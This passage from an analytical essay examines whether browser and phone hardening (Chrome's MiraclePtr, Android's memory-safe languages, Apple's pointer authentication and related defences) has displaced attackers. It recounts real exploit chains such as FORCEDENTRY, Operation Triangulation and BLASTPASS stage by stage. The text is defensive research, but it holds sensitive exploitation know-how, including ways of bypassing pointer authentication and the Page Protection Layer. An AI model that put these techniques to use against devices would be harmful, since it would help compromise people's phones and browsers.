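| 2025 | 7 | Not a security bug |

The reclassification can't explain the first and largest drop, since the number of reports fell by 105 between 2022 and 2025, and 65 of that decline had occurred by the end of 2023. The lower reward could explain part of that first drop, but only for half a year. The later drops coincide with the new rules, so nobody can tell from these counts how much of them reflects safer code.

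MiraclePtr's measured coverage gives a rough estimate of its expected direct effect. If 90% of the 112 reports in 2022 were use-after-frees and MiraclePtr covered 57% of those, removing the covered bugs would leave about 55 reports. The 2023 count was close to that, but the 2025 count was an eighth of it. MiraclePtr may cover user-interface code better than average, and Google kept extending its coverage. Researchers may also have stopped searching this area because most of the bugs they found there no longer earned a reward. Chromium's rules also exclude bugs that need clicks no real user would make, which removes some of the remaining reports.

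Users still benefit, because a bug that MiraclePtr covers is hard to exploit however Google classifies it. Crashes caused by MiraclePtr also helped Google find five of six critical vulnerabilities that it identified in the standard version of Chrome in 2023. But use-after-free bugs have not disappeared. Mondoo's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-10900* describes one in Chrome's password feature on the Mac that an attacker could trigger by persuading someone to make particular gestures. Google rated it critical in 2026, so MiraclePtr presumably did not cover it.

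Researchers also targeted MiraclePtr. According to the Chromium project, the highest reward for a single Chrome bug in 2024, $100,115, went to a researcher called Micky for bypassing it. TechRadar's *Google increases Chrome bug bounty rewards up to $250,000* reports that Google then raised its offer for a bypass to $250,128.

### How attackers left the sandbox in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 90 zero-days that Google knew attackers had exploited in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, or at most eight, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022.

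The review also describes the sandbox escapes discovered that year. Each depended on a particular operating system or graphics chip, so none would work everywhere the browser ran. It discusses five, two tied to operating systems and three to graphics hardware.

One of the five was a logic bug in Chrome on Windows. In March 2025 attackers emailed invitations to a Russian policy forum, and anyone who opened the link in Chrome was infected without a further click. *Mem3nt0 mori*, an analysis by Kaspersky, the security company that caught the attack, explains the escape. Windows programs refer to resources through handles, and a few special handle values refer to whichever part of the program uses them. Chrome's browser process passed handles between less privileged processes and failed to recognise one of these special values, so it gave the renderer a handle to part of the browser process.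 The escape itself corrupted no memory, so a defence against use-after-free would not have stopped it.

Another was a use-after-free in the graphics software that Qualcomm supplies for Android phones. A web page could trigger it with a particular series of drawing commands and take control of Chrome's GPU process. Attackers combined it with a flaw in the renderer and another in Qualcomm's kernel driver. MiraclePtr was designed for this type of bug, but this one was in Qualcomm's library, whose pointers Google had not rewritten.

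In at least three of the five "generic" escapes, the browser failed to check something at the point where it meets the system beneath it. Google fixed the Windows escape by changing Chrome. It fixed the escape through the graphics library for Arm's Mali chips by making ANGLE, the layer that passes web graphics commands to the chip, reject the harmful sequence. On Apple devices, ANGLE itself had passed on the wrong size for a block of memory. Zheng and colleagues had found that Chrome's automated tests exercised only 34% of ANGLE's code, and 0.1% of the part of the browser that exposes its graphics commands to web pages.

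Five escapes are too few to establish a trend. If half of earlier escapes were generic, five in a row without one would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and if a third were, about 13% of the time. The review does not give the earlier proportion. It lists three generic escapes with identifiers from 2021 and 2023, so at least some appeared after MiraclePtr had reached Windows and Android.

### Fewer attacks or better hidden ones

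Charrier and colleagues suggest that browser zero-days have fallen because hardening is working and because attackers have become harder to observe.

The Windows case supports the second explanation. Each victim got a personal link that soon stopped working, and a script on the page first checked that the visitor was using a real browser. By the time Kaspersky's analysts visited the site, it only redirected them to the forum's genuine page. They recovered the escape but never the exploit meant to take over the renderer. If that exploit used a zero-day, this attack did not add it to the count. Browser exploits like this are probably easier to hide than most exploits because they come from a server that the attacker can switch off.

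However, researchers recovered more complete exploit chains from phones in 2025 than in earlier years, which is hard to reconcile with attackers getting better at hiding exploits in general. The number of zero-days that Google tracked across all products also stayed within its usual range of 60 to 100. If concealment explains the fall, attackers must have become better at hiding browser exploits in particular.

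Google's counting method may also explain some of the fall. It counts vulnerabilities, not attacks, and assigns each one to a product. A single attack that takes over a phone through a web page may use one flaw in the browser, one in a graphics library and one in the operating system. Zero-days in operating systems rose from 31 in 2024 to 39 in 2025. If attackers who used to need two browser flaws now use one together with two from elsewhere, the browser's share falls even though just as many people are attacked through their browsers.

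The kind of escape is therefore better evidence for hardening than the number. Concealment alone would not explain why the escapes that were discovered all depended on a particular system, unless attackers hid generic escapes more carefully. That is possible, since an escape that works everywhere is worth more. Most likely, hardening made generic escapes scarcer, and the fall in the count exaggerates how much safer browsers have become. MiraclePtr's contribution is unknown, because Google also reduced the system interfaces open to renderers and added other defences over the same years.

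Some attackers used the older tactic of choosing a less protected target. Google found one flaw through MiraclePtr crashes and fixed it in Chrome 105. Months later, the flaw appeared in an exploit against users of another browser built on the same code, whose maker had not yet shipped the fix.

### How new the escapes were

Most of the 2025 escapes rank low in novelty. The Qualcomm bug belonged to a familiar class and was in a neighbouring component, and attacking the system beneath the browser was one of the two routes Google had described in 2022. This fits a modest form of displacement, in which attackers apply their existing skills to nearby targets.

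A sandbox escape on Android comes closer to a new technique. It used a notification to send malformed data from the renderer to a highly privileged system service, causing a use-after-free. Charrier and colleagues write that the type of vulnerability and the way the attackers reached it "may be new publicly". But they had already seen attackers escape Chrome's sandbox by the same route, using related bugs for which patches existed.

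The Windows bug is the strongest candidate for a new class. Kaspersky's analysts, who had reported dozens of exploited zero-days, said that it puzzled them and called it an example of "a whole class of vulnerabilities" that might be present in other programs. Firefox's developers did find a similar pattern in their own code, according to *CVE-2025-2857* in the American government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Yet Chrome already checked for another special Windows handle, so its developers knew about the hazard but had covered it incompletely. The bug is new only if the classification is fine enough to have an entry for special Windows handles, since it also fits an old, broad category such as "privileged code trusts a message it should have checked".

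Within weeks of the patch, someone using the same name as the winner of the 2024 reward, Micky, reported a related logic bug in the same message-passing component of Chrome. Risky Bulletin's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* says that the flaw attackers had exploited inspired the search. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025) lists the new bug as affecting Chrome on Windows, so it was not a generic escape either.

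## Android: memory-safe languages and the bugs that remain

MiraclePtr makes bugs in Chrome's code harder to exploit but doesn't remove them. On Android, Google has also tried to stop its programmers from writing such bugs. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors, for new code. By 2024, reports of memory bugs had fallen by more than four fifths. But reports of other bugs doubled in the first three years, which could mean that attackers or bug hunters turned to other kinds of bugs, or that Android got bigger.

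### What the languages prevent

Most of Android's code is in C and C++, where the programmer must make sure a program touches only the memory it should. In Java and Kotlin, the system does this while the program runs. It checks each access to a list against the list's length, and it releases memory only once nothing refers to it. An overlong name then causes an error instead of an overflow, and the program has no pointers to released memory.

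This protection slows programs and uses extra memory, which is often unacceptable in low-level code such as a Bluetooth component. Rust, which Android has supported since version 12, does much of the same work before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was in a memory-safe language.

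These languages don't ensure that a program does what its designers intended. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the Java code behind Android's accessibility services. A logic error could let an app open a screen from the background when it should have had to wait, and so gain privileges it should not have had. The flaw would remain even if every memory access in that code were valid.

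Programmers can also step outside the protection of memory-safe languages. Java code calls C and C++ through the Java Native Interface, and no process on Android is purely Java. Rust's "unsafe" keyword marks blocks where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check, such as communicating with hardware. According to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), about 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Vander Stoep also describes the first memory bug that Google found in that code, a buffer overflow in an image decoder, which the company fixed before any public release. The phone's memory manager would have contained the bug anyway. It surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that no program may touch, so the overflow would have caused a crash.

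One memory bug in roughly 5 million lines of Rust is a rate of 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison favors Rust a little because people have had many more years to find bugs in the older code, and one bug is too few to estimate a rate precisely. But even if four or five more bugs have gone unnoticed, the rate would be only about one per million. The unsafe blocks also have far fewer memory bugs than the 200 that their roughly 200,000 lines would contain at the C and C++ rate.

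### Why the count fell so fast

Google did not rewrite the old code, because it relied on vulnerabilities becoming rarer as code ages. In a 2024 post, it explained that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that their number in a given piece of code decays exponentially as people find and fix them. If the average vulnerability lasts λ years, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google used an average of 2.5 years in a simulation, which would leave five-year-old code with e^(−2), or about one seventh, of its original vulnerability density. A large study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which would leave a bit under a third.

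Under the formula, if Google had stopped adding memory-unsafe code in 2019, the 223 memory bugs reported that year should have fallen to about 67 in 2022 and 30 in 2024. The actual figures were nearly as low, at 85 and a projected 36, although Google kept adding C++ throughout, and more of it than Rust until about 2024. Something besides the new languages must have helped, and Google suggests that its parallel work on testing and hardening the old code did.

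Old code still contains serious bugs. The November 2026 security bulletin, Google's monthly list of Android fixes, led with a heap overflow that an attacker could exploit without the user doing anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) traced it to C++ code that makes preview images, in a file with a 2017 copyright notice, though nobody has established when the flaw entered the file.

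### The counts behind the shares

Google's series covers high- and critical-severity flaws in the bulletins, whether outsiders or Google's own staff found them. Google publishes the number of memory bugs and their share of the total. Dividing the number by the share gives the total, and subtracting the memory bugs from that gives the number of other bugs.

| Year | Memory bugs | Share of all bugs | Total (derived) | Other bugs (derived) |
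|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 293 | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 35–36% | 236–243 | 151–158 |
| 2024 | 36 | 24% | 150 | 114 |

The 2024 count is an extrapolation from 27 memory bugs by September. For 2025, Vander Stoep gives only memory bugs' share of the total, which dropped below 20% for the first time. Other bugs therefore outnumbered memory bugs by more than four to one, but we can't tell from that ratio whether there were more of these other bugs than in 2024.

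In 2022 Google said the number of bugs in Android's security bulletins had stayed somewhat steady over four years, at around 20 a month. The derived totals match that figure for 2022, but imply about 24 a month in 2019 and 12 or 13 in 2024.

A composition effect explains part of the change. Unlike the logic bugs in the invented example, which stayed flat, Android's other bugs doubled by 2022. If they had stayed at 70, memory bugs would have made up 55% of the total that year. The drop in memory bugs therefore accounts for about half of the 40-point fall in their share, and the doubling of the other bugs accounts for the rest. After 2022, other bugs declined too, and the share of memory bugs fell only because memory bugs declined faster.

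The counts also limit how much displacement there can have been. Between 2019 and 2022, Android's count of memory bugs fell by 138, while its count of other bugs rose by between 81 and 88. If nothing else was reducing the number of other bugs, at most about 60% of the missing memory bugs could have been replaced by bugs of another class. By 2024, the fall since 2019 was 187 and the rise was 44, which lowers the maximum to 24%.

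Growth in the code could account for all of that remaining increase. Google's simulation assumes that a code base doubles every six years, which Google says is similar to the growth of Android and its other projects. If the number of other bugs had grown in proportion, 70 in 2019 would have become about 99 in 2022 and 125 in 2024. The actual count was some 50 to 60 above that projection in 2022 and slightly below it in 2024, so only the temporary rise around 2022 still needs explaining.

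Google said in 2022 that Java's bugs, which are mostly logic bugs, are over-represented because Java code provides most of the functions that apps can call. This explains why such bugs are common, but not why they doubled in three years, since apps were already calling mostly Java code in 2019.

### Bug hunters and their tools

Bug hunters who found fewer memory bugs may have spent more time on permission checks, which would produce the bulge even if attackers changed nothing. The bulletins list reported bugs but not the hours spent looking for them. Google said that reports were unusually high in 2023, when memory bugs also rose slightly. A rise in both classes at once points more to increased searching overall than to a switch from one class to the other.

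The search for bugs has since grown a great deal. Google (2026) paid researchers over $17 million in 2025 across all its reward programmes, more than 40% above the 2024 figure. Automated tools then increased the scale further. By March 2026, Chrome's developers had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google. In May the company rewrote its reward rules for Android and Chrome to favour classes of bug that AI tools struggle to find (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, 2026). In October, Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026) reported that Google had stopped accepting product reports in its programme for open-source software after a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid.

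The number of flaws in Android's bulletins now varies widely from month to month. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) counts 122 in the June 2026 bulletin, 216 in November's and 25 in October's. June's total includes flaws in chipmakers' code, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's series, but 70 of the flaws were in the part of the update that covers Android itself. That is nearly half of the 150 or so that the series implies for all of 2024. Tools that search old C++ as thoroughly as new code could raise the count of memory bugs again even if Google doesn't change how it writes software, and reward rules that favour hard-to-automate bugs could raise the count of other bugs.

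The share of Android bugs attributed to memory safety depends partly on how people classify them. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) sorted 510 flaws by hand and classed 103 of them, or 20%, as weaknesses that affect memory. Two years later, Google's own figure was 76%. The two samples differ in other ways too, but a gap that wide is a reason not to compare one organisation's shares with another's.

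### How severe the remaining bugs are

Google reported in 2022 that memory bugs in Android tended to be much more dangerous than other kinds, such as logic bugs. They made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in that year's security bulletins but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those an attacker could exploit remotely. These shares imply that a memory bug was about eleven times as likely as any other to be rated critical.

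A flaw in a permission check usually exposes one particular set of information, and usually only to an attacker whose code is already on the phone. But a memory bug can let the attacker run code inside a process and use everything that process can reach, including its connections to other processes. Google added that it scans apps for misuse of Android's functions before publishing them, which gives it a chance to catch the malicious apps that attackers tend to need to exploit logic bugs.

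The severity figures are partly circular, however, because Google's rules give the highest ratings to flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, which is what memory bugs are good for. Ratings also change. Project Zero (2026), Google's in-house team of vulnerability researchers, built an attack that took control of a Pixel 9 without any action by its owner. The attack needed only two bugs, and Android had at first rated both moderate. Neither would have counted at that rating in Google's series, which covers only high and critical flaws. Three months after the report, Google raised one to high. Samsung rated the other critical, and Android has since changed its rules so that future bugs of that type will be rated critical too.

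Actual attacks provide a more independent check. Google wrote in 2022 that over "the past few years" memory bugs had accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that it could confirm attackers had exploited. If that period began in 2019, when memory bugs were 76% of all reports, their average share of reports was probably between 50% and 60%. On that basis, attackers exploited a given memory bug two to three times as often as a given bug of another kind. Comparing 78% with 36% would suggest six times as often, but 36% is the share of reports for a single year.

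Google's 2024 post repeated that memory bugs are more severe and more likely to be exploited, but gave no new percentages. The June 2026 bulletin allows a rough update on severity. Mynavi News' *Androidに122件の脆弱性、1件は標的型攻撃に悪用の可能性* (2026) lists its 18 critical flaws by type. Six are plain memory errors, such as buffer overflows. Nine are integer overflows, in which a calculation's result is too large for its allotted space and wraps round to a wrong value. A program that uses this value as a length may overrun a buffer, but it may also just crash, and six of the nine are listed as causing a crash or similar disruption. The remaining three have other causes. Memory errors therefore make up between a third and five sixths of the critical flaws, depending on how many of the integer overflows corrupt memory. The top of that range is close to the 86% of 2022, but the data covers only one month and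 includes chipmakers' code, so it can't narrow the range.

The one flaw in that bulletin that attackers may have used was also an integer overflow, this time in the Android framework, which provides services that apps call directly. According to Help Net Security's *Google fixes actively exploited Android vulnerability (CVE-2025-48595)* (2026), the most likely route was a malicious app that victims had been tricked into installing.

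### Why attackers may keep choosing memory corruption

Google's figures show what attackers have preferred so far. *Why exploits prefer memory corruption*, a 2024 essay on an exploitation blog, gives a reason to expect that preference to continue after the switch to memory-safe languages, at least in attacks on phones, browsers and personal computers.

The argument rests on the idea of a weird machine, a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. Dullien later built a formal definition of an exploit around it in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. A computer's state is everything its memory holds at one moment. With n bits of memory there are 2^n possible states, so even a tiny ticket machine with 16 bits has 65,536. Its designers have only a few of these in mind, such as "waiting for coins" and "printing", and each instruction moves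 the machine from one state to the next along a path they planned.

A memory bug can put the machine in a state that nobody planned. The program keeps following its instructions, each of which now leads from one unplanned state to another. Dullien treats these steps as random links between states. In a network with enough random links, most points belong to one large cluster in which every point can be reached from every other. Almost any unplanned state therefore probably has some route to the state the attacker wants. The program has become a machine with an accidental instruction set, and the attacker programs it by choosing the input. In the essay's example, a malicious text message causes a write past the end of a buffer in a phone's messaging app, and the attacker can then reach a state in which the phone uploads all its owner's photos.

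A logic bug in a memory-safe program lets an attacker do far less than a memory-corruption bug does. The essay's example is an attacker who wants to fill all of memory with copies of one value. A memory-corruption bug could allow this by making the program jump to a function that fills memory. A memory-safe program can't reach that state however badly its logic fails, because the language never lets it write over memory it doesn't own. The web shop that fails to check whose invoice it is showing will reveal every invoice, but the same mistake won't make it send email or install software.

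The author admits that this part is intuition without mathematics, and sketches how it might fail. If the states are arrangements of a program's objects instead of raw bits, and the instructions are those of the safe language, then the steps after a logic bug could look random again. A large enough memory-safe program might contain its own weird machine, but the argument gives no way to tell how large.

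In practice, someone who exploits a memory bug usually turns it into two simple tools, one that reads any address and one that writes to any address. The rest of the attack uses only those tools, so when a vendor patches the bug, the attacker can substitute another and keep everything else. Logic bugs are seldom interchangeable in this way, because each gives its own narrow power and needs its own plan. The difference matters more in an exploit chain, where the attacker needs enough control at each stage to attack the next boundary. Apple has tried to end the interchangeability of memory bugs, as the section on memory tagging describes.

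### Corruption without an unsafe language

The essay predicts that memory corruption will last. Memory-unsafe code is one cause of it, and safe languages remove that cause but not others. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own in 2024, Manfred Paul exploited a flaw in how a browser handled WebAssembly. The browser was supposed to limit how many data types a page could define, because the highest-numbered types had special built-in meanings. The limit failed, so a page could define a type that the browser treated as a built-in one. The browser then left a safety check out of the machine code it generated, which led to memory corruption. The original mistake was a logic bug that could also have occurred in Rust.

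The essay's author had also seen a small shift of this kind among attacks on the kernel, the core of the operating system. Attackers were moving from use-after-free bugs to logic bugs in the management of page tables, the records that determine which physical memory each program may use. A mistake there can give a program access to memory that belongs to something else, without the usual error of reading or writing past a boundary. This is a modest case of displacement by cause, because the attackers found another way to the same effect and can still use their existing tools for reading and writing memory.

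Android's Java layer shows that attackers can also move from logic flaws to memory corruption. According to Charrier and colleagues, the older bugs on the route used by the 2025 notification exploit came from two pieces of code interpreting the same message differently, which is closer to a logic bug. The 2025 exploit instead corrupted memory in the Android Runtime, the software that translates apps' Java code into machine instructions, by making it build an object that should never have existed.

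Attackers can also still find ordinary memory bugs in code that Google's counts leave out. The counts cover changes to the Android platform, whether written by Google or an open-source project, but not everything that phone makers and chip companies add. Of the two bugs in Project Zero's attack, one was in an audio decoder licensed from Dolby, which Android's message transcription runs on incoming recordings before anyone plays them. The other was in a driver, the code that operates a piece of hardware. After weeks of preparing tools, the team found the decoder bug in less than two days of review and the driver bug in less than one. It estimated that exploiting them took eight person-weeks and three weeks, respectively.

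Project Zero calls drivers a "soft target" and counts 16 driver bugs that Google has caught attackers exploiting on Android since 2023. This is probably the strongest evidence of where attackers go, and it suggests that they exploit familiar bugs in less protected code. It doesn't show that Rust pushed them toward drivers, which were already attractive targets. Google has begun using Rust in this code too, with a first production driver and, in April 2026, in the software that runs the Pixel's modem. On the iPhone and Mac, the compiler adds extra bounds checks to the same Dolby decoder, and Project Zero had not managed to exploit the bug there.

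### What would refute the argument

The essay started from the figure that 60–70% of bugs exploited in real attacks up to 2021 involved memory corruption. Charrier and colleagues put memory corruption at about 35% of the zero-days of 2025. The lower figure does not necessarily contradict the essay, whose claim concerns devices that people use themselves. Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, 43 were in enterprise products, where attackers often use simpler flaws such as command injection. If all 32 or so memory-corruption zero-days were among the other 47, their share of that group would be about 67%, within the earlier range. The real share is lower if any were in enterprise products, but the published figures do not include that breakdown.

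The number of zero-days found in phone operating systems does not settle the question either. Google counted 17 in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, including those in iPhones. Longer exploit chains and more complete recovery of chains in 2025 both raise the count, so the increase that year may not reflect more attacks or a change of method.

A better test would sort only the bugs that attackers used on phones, including those in drivers and licensed components, and record both what caused each bug and what it did to memory. If the test recorded only causes, a page-table bug would count as evidence for a move to logic bugs, even though it gave the attacker the same control as a memory bug. The argument would be weaker if the share of exploited bugs that corrupt memory fell towards the share of memory bugs among serious reports, now below 20%, because that would mean attackers were using whatever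 was available. It would be weaker still if several spyware makers regularly took over fully updated phones with chains in which no stage corrupted memory. A single such chain would prove little, because the author accepts that a few exceptional logic bugs let an attacker run code directly.

A single year in which half or fewer of the bugs attackers used were memory bugs would be only weak evidence of a change, because the numbers are small. If attackers use ten known Android bugs a year and the true share of memory bugs is still 78%, chance alone would produce such a year about one time in twenty. A lasting fall in the number of attacks would not count against the argument, since attackers who want memory corruption may stop attacking if they can no longer manage it.

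## iPhone spyware: longer exploit chains and logic bugs

The companies that sell iPhone spyware to governments should be the attackers most likely to invent something new when a defence blocks them, because they have money, specialist staff and customers who want access to one particular person's phone. Researchers have analysed several of their attacks stage by stage, in enough detail to count the flaws in each and sort them by type. The sample is small and includes only detected attacks.

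### Apple's defences up to 2024

- **Code signing** (from the iPhone's early years): the phone runs only software that carries an approved digital signature.
- **Sandboxing** (also early): each app, and many parts of the system, can reach only its own files and a limited set of services.
- **Pointer authentication** (2018): the processor adds a cryptographic signature to addresses that steer a program and checks it before jumping to them.
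- **BlastDoor** (iOS 14, 2020): a tightly sandboxed process unpacks incoming iMessages before the rest of the phone handles them.
- **Typed memory allocators** (2021 for the kernel, 2023 for apps): the memory manager keeps different types of object apart, so an attacker can't easily put one in the place of another.
- **Lockdown Mode** (2022): an optional setting for people at high risk turns off features that attackers often use, such as most message attachments.

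Recent iPhones also have a Page Protection Layer, which guards the most sensitive parts of kernel memory even from an attacker who can already write to the rest of it. *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Apple's 2025 announcement of a defence covered in the next section, says pointer authentication has made exploits considerably more complex.

### Trident, 2016

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages promising secrets about torture in the country's prisons if he opened a link. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, whose staff opened the link on a spare iPhone and watched it install spyware. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) reported that the spyware appeared to be Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments.

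The chain used three flaws. The first corrupted memory in WebKit, Safari's browser engine. The second revealed where the kernel was in memory, and the third corrupted the kernel's memory so that the attackers could switch off code signing. Windows attackers had combined leaks with memory corruption this way for years. The target was unusual, since Citizen Lab knew of no earlier targeted attack that had remotely broken an iPhone's restrictions.

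### FORCEDENTRY, 2021

Five years later NSO's customers could infect an iPhone without any action by its owner, in what is known as a zero-click attack. Beer and Groß (2021), of Project Zero, analysed one that Citizen Lab had captured when it was used against a Saudi activist. It arrived through iMessage as a file with a .gif extension. iMessage copied such files to make animations loop, and the copying function identified the format from a file's contents and ignored its name. The file was actually a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format that office scanners once used to compress black-and-white pages.

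BlastDoor was already in place, but this copying step ran in another, less restricted process. The attack therefore went around the new defence, although the title and text of a forum post, *How FORCEDENTRY Broke Apple's Security*, suggest that it broke through.

The flaw was ordinary, but the attackers exploited it in an unusual way. The decoder added up the number of symbols on the page, and a crafted file made the total wrap round to a small number, so the program reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. To beat address randomisation, an exploit usually has to do arithmetic while it runs. A script can do this on a web page, but an image decoder runs no scripts.

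JBIG2 does, however, combine blocks of pixels using logical operations such as AND and XOR. After the overflow, the decoder no longer knew where its canvas ended, so these operations also worked on the memory beyond it. Applied to single bits a and b, they give

NAND(a, b) = (a AND b) XOR 1,

and enough NAND operations can carry out any computation. The file contained over 70,000 drawing commands that together formed a small computer, with its own registers and a 64-bit adder. This is a weird machine of the kind described in the Android section, and its designers built it from an image format.

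The little computer was used only to start the escape from the sandbox. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the escape used only logic bugs, and they could not clearly separate the features it used from the vulnerabilities.

Apple's libraries let programs filter lists with short expressions, such as one that keeps only names beginning with "t". Since 2007 these expressions have also been able to call library functions, so a filter can be a whole program stored as data. Apple foresaw that one process might send another a malicious filter, so a filter that arrives from outside does nothing until the receiving code approves it.

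The attackers needed code that would approve a filter without examining it, and found it in an obscure library called PrototypeTools. As soon as a process unpacked one of the library's objects, the object approved and ran any filter inside it. The target process had not loaded PrototypeTools, so the attackers first sent it an object describing a synthetic voice. Setting up the voice also loaded the library. The process accepted both objects because its programmers had declared one of its functions to accept objects of any type.

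At each step the code ran as its programmers had written it, and no program accessed memory it shouldn't have. Pointer authentication and memory tagging (a hardware check on memory use that phones did not yet have) cannot detect such an attack. The attack also did not depend on a particular version of iOS, whereas memory exploits usually need adjusting for each one.

This is why the escape counts as exotic, but it was more a new technique than a new class of attack. Unpacking objects from an untrusted sender was a known weakness, which Project Zero had examined on the iPhone in 2019. A hacking competition that year required contestants to turn filter expressions into programs, and Groß published a related method for forging objects in 2020. NSO's developers combined these ideas into a working attack. Apple then greatly restricted what the expressions could do in iOS 15.1. Researchers never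 saw the rest of the chain, which the phone downloaded from the attackers' server.

Beer and Groß expected attackers to shift to logic bugs over the next few years if memory tagging worked as promised.

### Operation Triangulation, 2023

The next chain that researchers published in detail used four zero-days and began with an iMessage attachment that needed no click, though its strangest part was in the hardware. Its targets included researchers at the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) called it the most sophisticated chain they had ever seen.

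The attachment exploited a flaw in an undocumented font instruction that Apple had supported since the early 1990s. The attackers then reused code already in memory, as in return-oriented programming, before using Apple's filter expressions again and running about 11,000 lines of JavaScript. An integer overflow in the kernel's memory mapping gave them access to all the phone's physical memory, but they still had to get past the Page Protection Layer.

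The attackers bypassed the protection through the phone's chip. Software controls a phone's hardware by writing to special registers, and Apple's firmware lists the addresses of the ones it uses. The attackers used registers that Larin could not find in any firmware or published source code. If a program wrote some data, a destination address and a short check value to these registers, the chip wrote the data to that address. Larin worked out that some of the registers controlled debugging of the graphics processor.

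He and his colleagues first thought the check value was a secret hash. In January 2024 the hardware specialist Hector Martin recognised it as an error-correcting code, which suggested a feature for testing the chip's cache memory. An attacker could find the code's lookup table by trial and error, but would also have to know that the feature existed, which registers operated it and in what order to use them. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers learned this.

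A patient outsider could find the weaknesses used in the other stages by studying the phone's software. This stage required knowledge of the chip that the software did not contain, so even a thorough review of the code would have missed the weakness. Larin had exploited the same general kind of weakness in 2019, when he used forgotten registers to break into the Blu-ray drives of Sony's PlayStation consoles, but he could learn how those registers worked from earlier Sony firmware that used them. A broad catalogue of risks might well have included leftover hardware features, but only somebody with the chip's internal documentation could easily have checked for this one.

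One of the four zero-days, a flaw in Safari, did not get the attackers past any new security boundary. They had already taken control of the kernel and could have installed their spyware immediately. Instead, they opened an invisible Safari window, checked who the victim was, and attacked the phone a second time, using the Safari flaw and the same two kernel-level flaws.

### BLASTPASS, 2023

In September 2023 Citizen Lab caught another zero-click attack by NSO, on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer (2025) says he expected to find a second weird machine and was completely wrong.

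The attack again used an image with a misleading file extension, now inside a pass for Apple's Wallet app. But this time BlastDoor handled the file, and the attack ran inside BlastDoor. A flaw in the decoder wrote one small value just past the end of a buffer, and the attackers could hardly vary that value. To make use of the flaw, they attached 5.5 MB of metadata to the image, which caused the phone to make nearly half a million memory allocations. These arranged memory so that the value landed in the memory manager's own records. Corrupting those records is an old method, used in early attacks on the Windows heap.

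Address randomisation didn't protect the victim, because the file already contained the right addresses for that phone. Beer thinks the attackers got them through a separate leak involving HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, and so didn't need a computer inside the image. They got past pointer authentication by swapping one table of functions for another. Many objects contain an address that leads to such a table, and Apple had signed the table's entries but not that address, so the attackers didn't have to forge a signature. NSO had apparently used this method since 2022.

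This time the attackers also encrypted the next stage, probably the sandbox escape, to hide it. The phone had to wait for another iMessage containing the key, and nobody has recovered that message.

### Coruna and DarkSword, 2026

In 2026 Google described two sets of exploits that its analysts had collected from real attacks, with chains that run from the web page to the kernel. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) covers a kit of 23 exploits, arranged in five full chains, for every major version of iOS from 13 to 17. Going by the versions Google lists for each exploit, an attacker needed five exploits for iOS 13, four for iOS 14 and 15, five for most of iOS 16 and four for iOS 17.

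The stages are much the same in each chain. One exploit gives the attacker control of memory in the browser, the next defeats pointer authentication, another takes over the kernel, and a fourth gets past the Page Protection Layer. On iOS 13 the kernel stage also needed an information leak. The kit has separate sandbox escapes only for iOS 16, presumably because on other versions the attackers could reach a kernel flaw directly from the browser.

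DarkSword, the second set, works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) lists six vulnerabilities. Two are memory corruption bugs in Safari's JavaScript engine that are used on different versions of iOS, so an attacker needed at most five vulnerabilities for any one phone. A third defeats pointer authentication. According to a repost of Google's findings, *DarkSword iOS Full-Chain Exploit Adopted by Multiple Threat Actors Across Distinct Campaigns*, the other three are in the graphics layer ANGLE and in the kernel's memory management and file system.

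### Did the chains grow longer?

The table counts a flaw as memory corruption if it corrupted memory, even if the cause was a miscalculated number. It also counts Triangulation's font and Safari flaws as memory corruption, because both let the attackers control what machine code ran next.

| Chain | Published | Flaws used on one phone | Memory corruption | Other kinds | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
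| Trident | 2016 | 3 | 2 | Kernel address leak | Nothing |
| FORCEDENTRY | 2021 | 2 or more | 1 | Logic bugs in the sandbox escape | Everything after the escape |
| Triangulation | 2023 | 4, plus a pointer authentication bypass | 3 | Undocumented hardware feature | Nothing |
| BLASTPASS | 2023 | 2 or more | 1 | Lax check on the image's format | Address leak and sandbox escape |
| Coruna | 2026 | 4 or 5 | At least 1 | Bypasses of hardware defences | Nothing |
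| DarkSword | 2026 | Up to 5 | At least 1 | Pointer authentication bypass | Nothing |

Complete chains grew from three flaws to four or five, but the growth seems to have come in a single step. Coruna's chains for iOS 17 have no more flaws than its chains for iOS 13, which came out four years earlier. The obvious cause of the step is two defenses that Mansoor's iPhone 6 lacked, pointer authentication and the Page Protection Layer. Ten of Coruna's 23 exploits serve only to defeat one or the other. Without the stages that defeat them, each of Coruna's chains would have two or three flaws, no more than Trident. The starting point is uncertain, though, because it rests on only one complete chain from before 2018.

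Beer argues that dividing a phone into isolated processes adds stages to an exploit chain without necessarily reducing the amount of code that a stranger's message can reach. A longer chain therefore does not mean that the initial break-in is harder.

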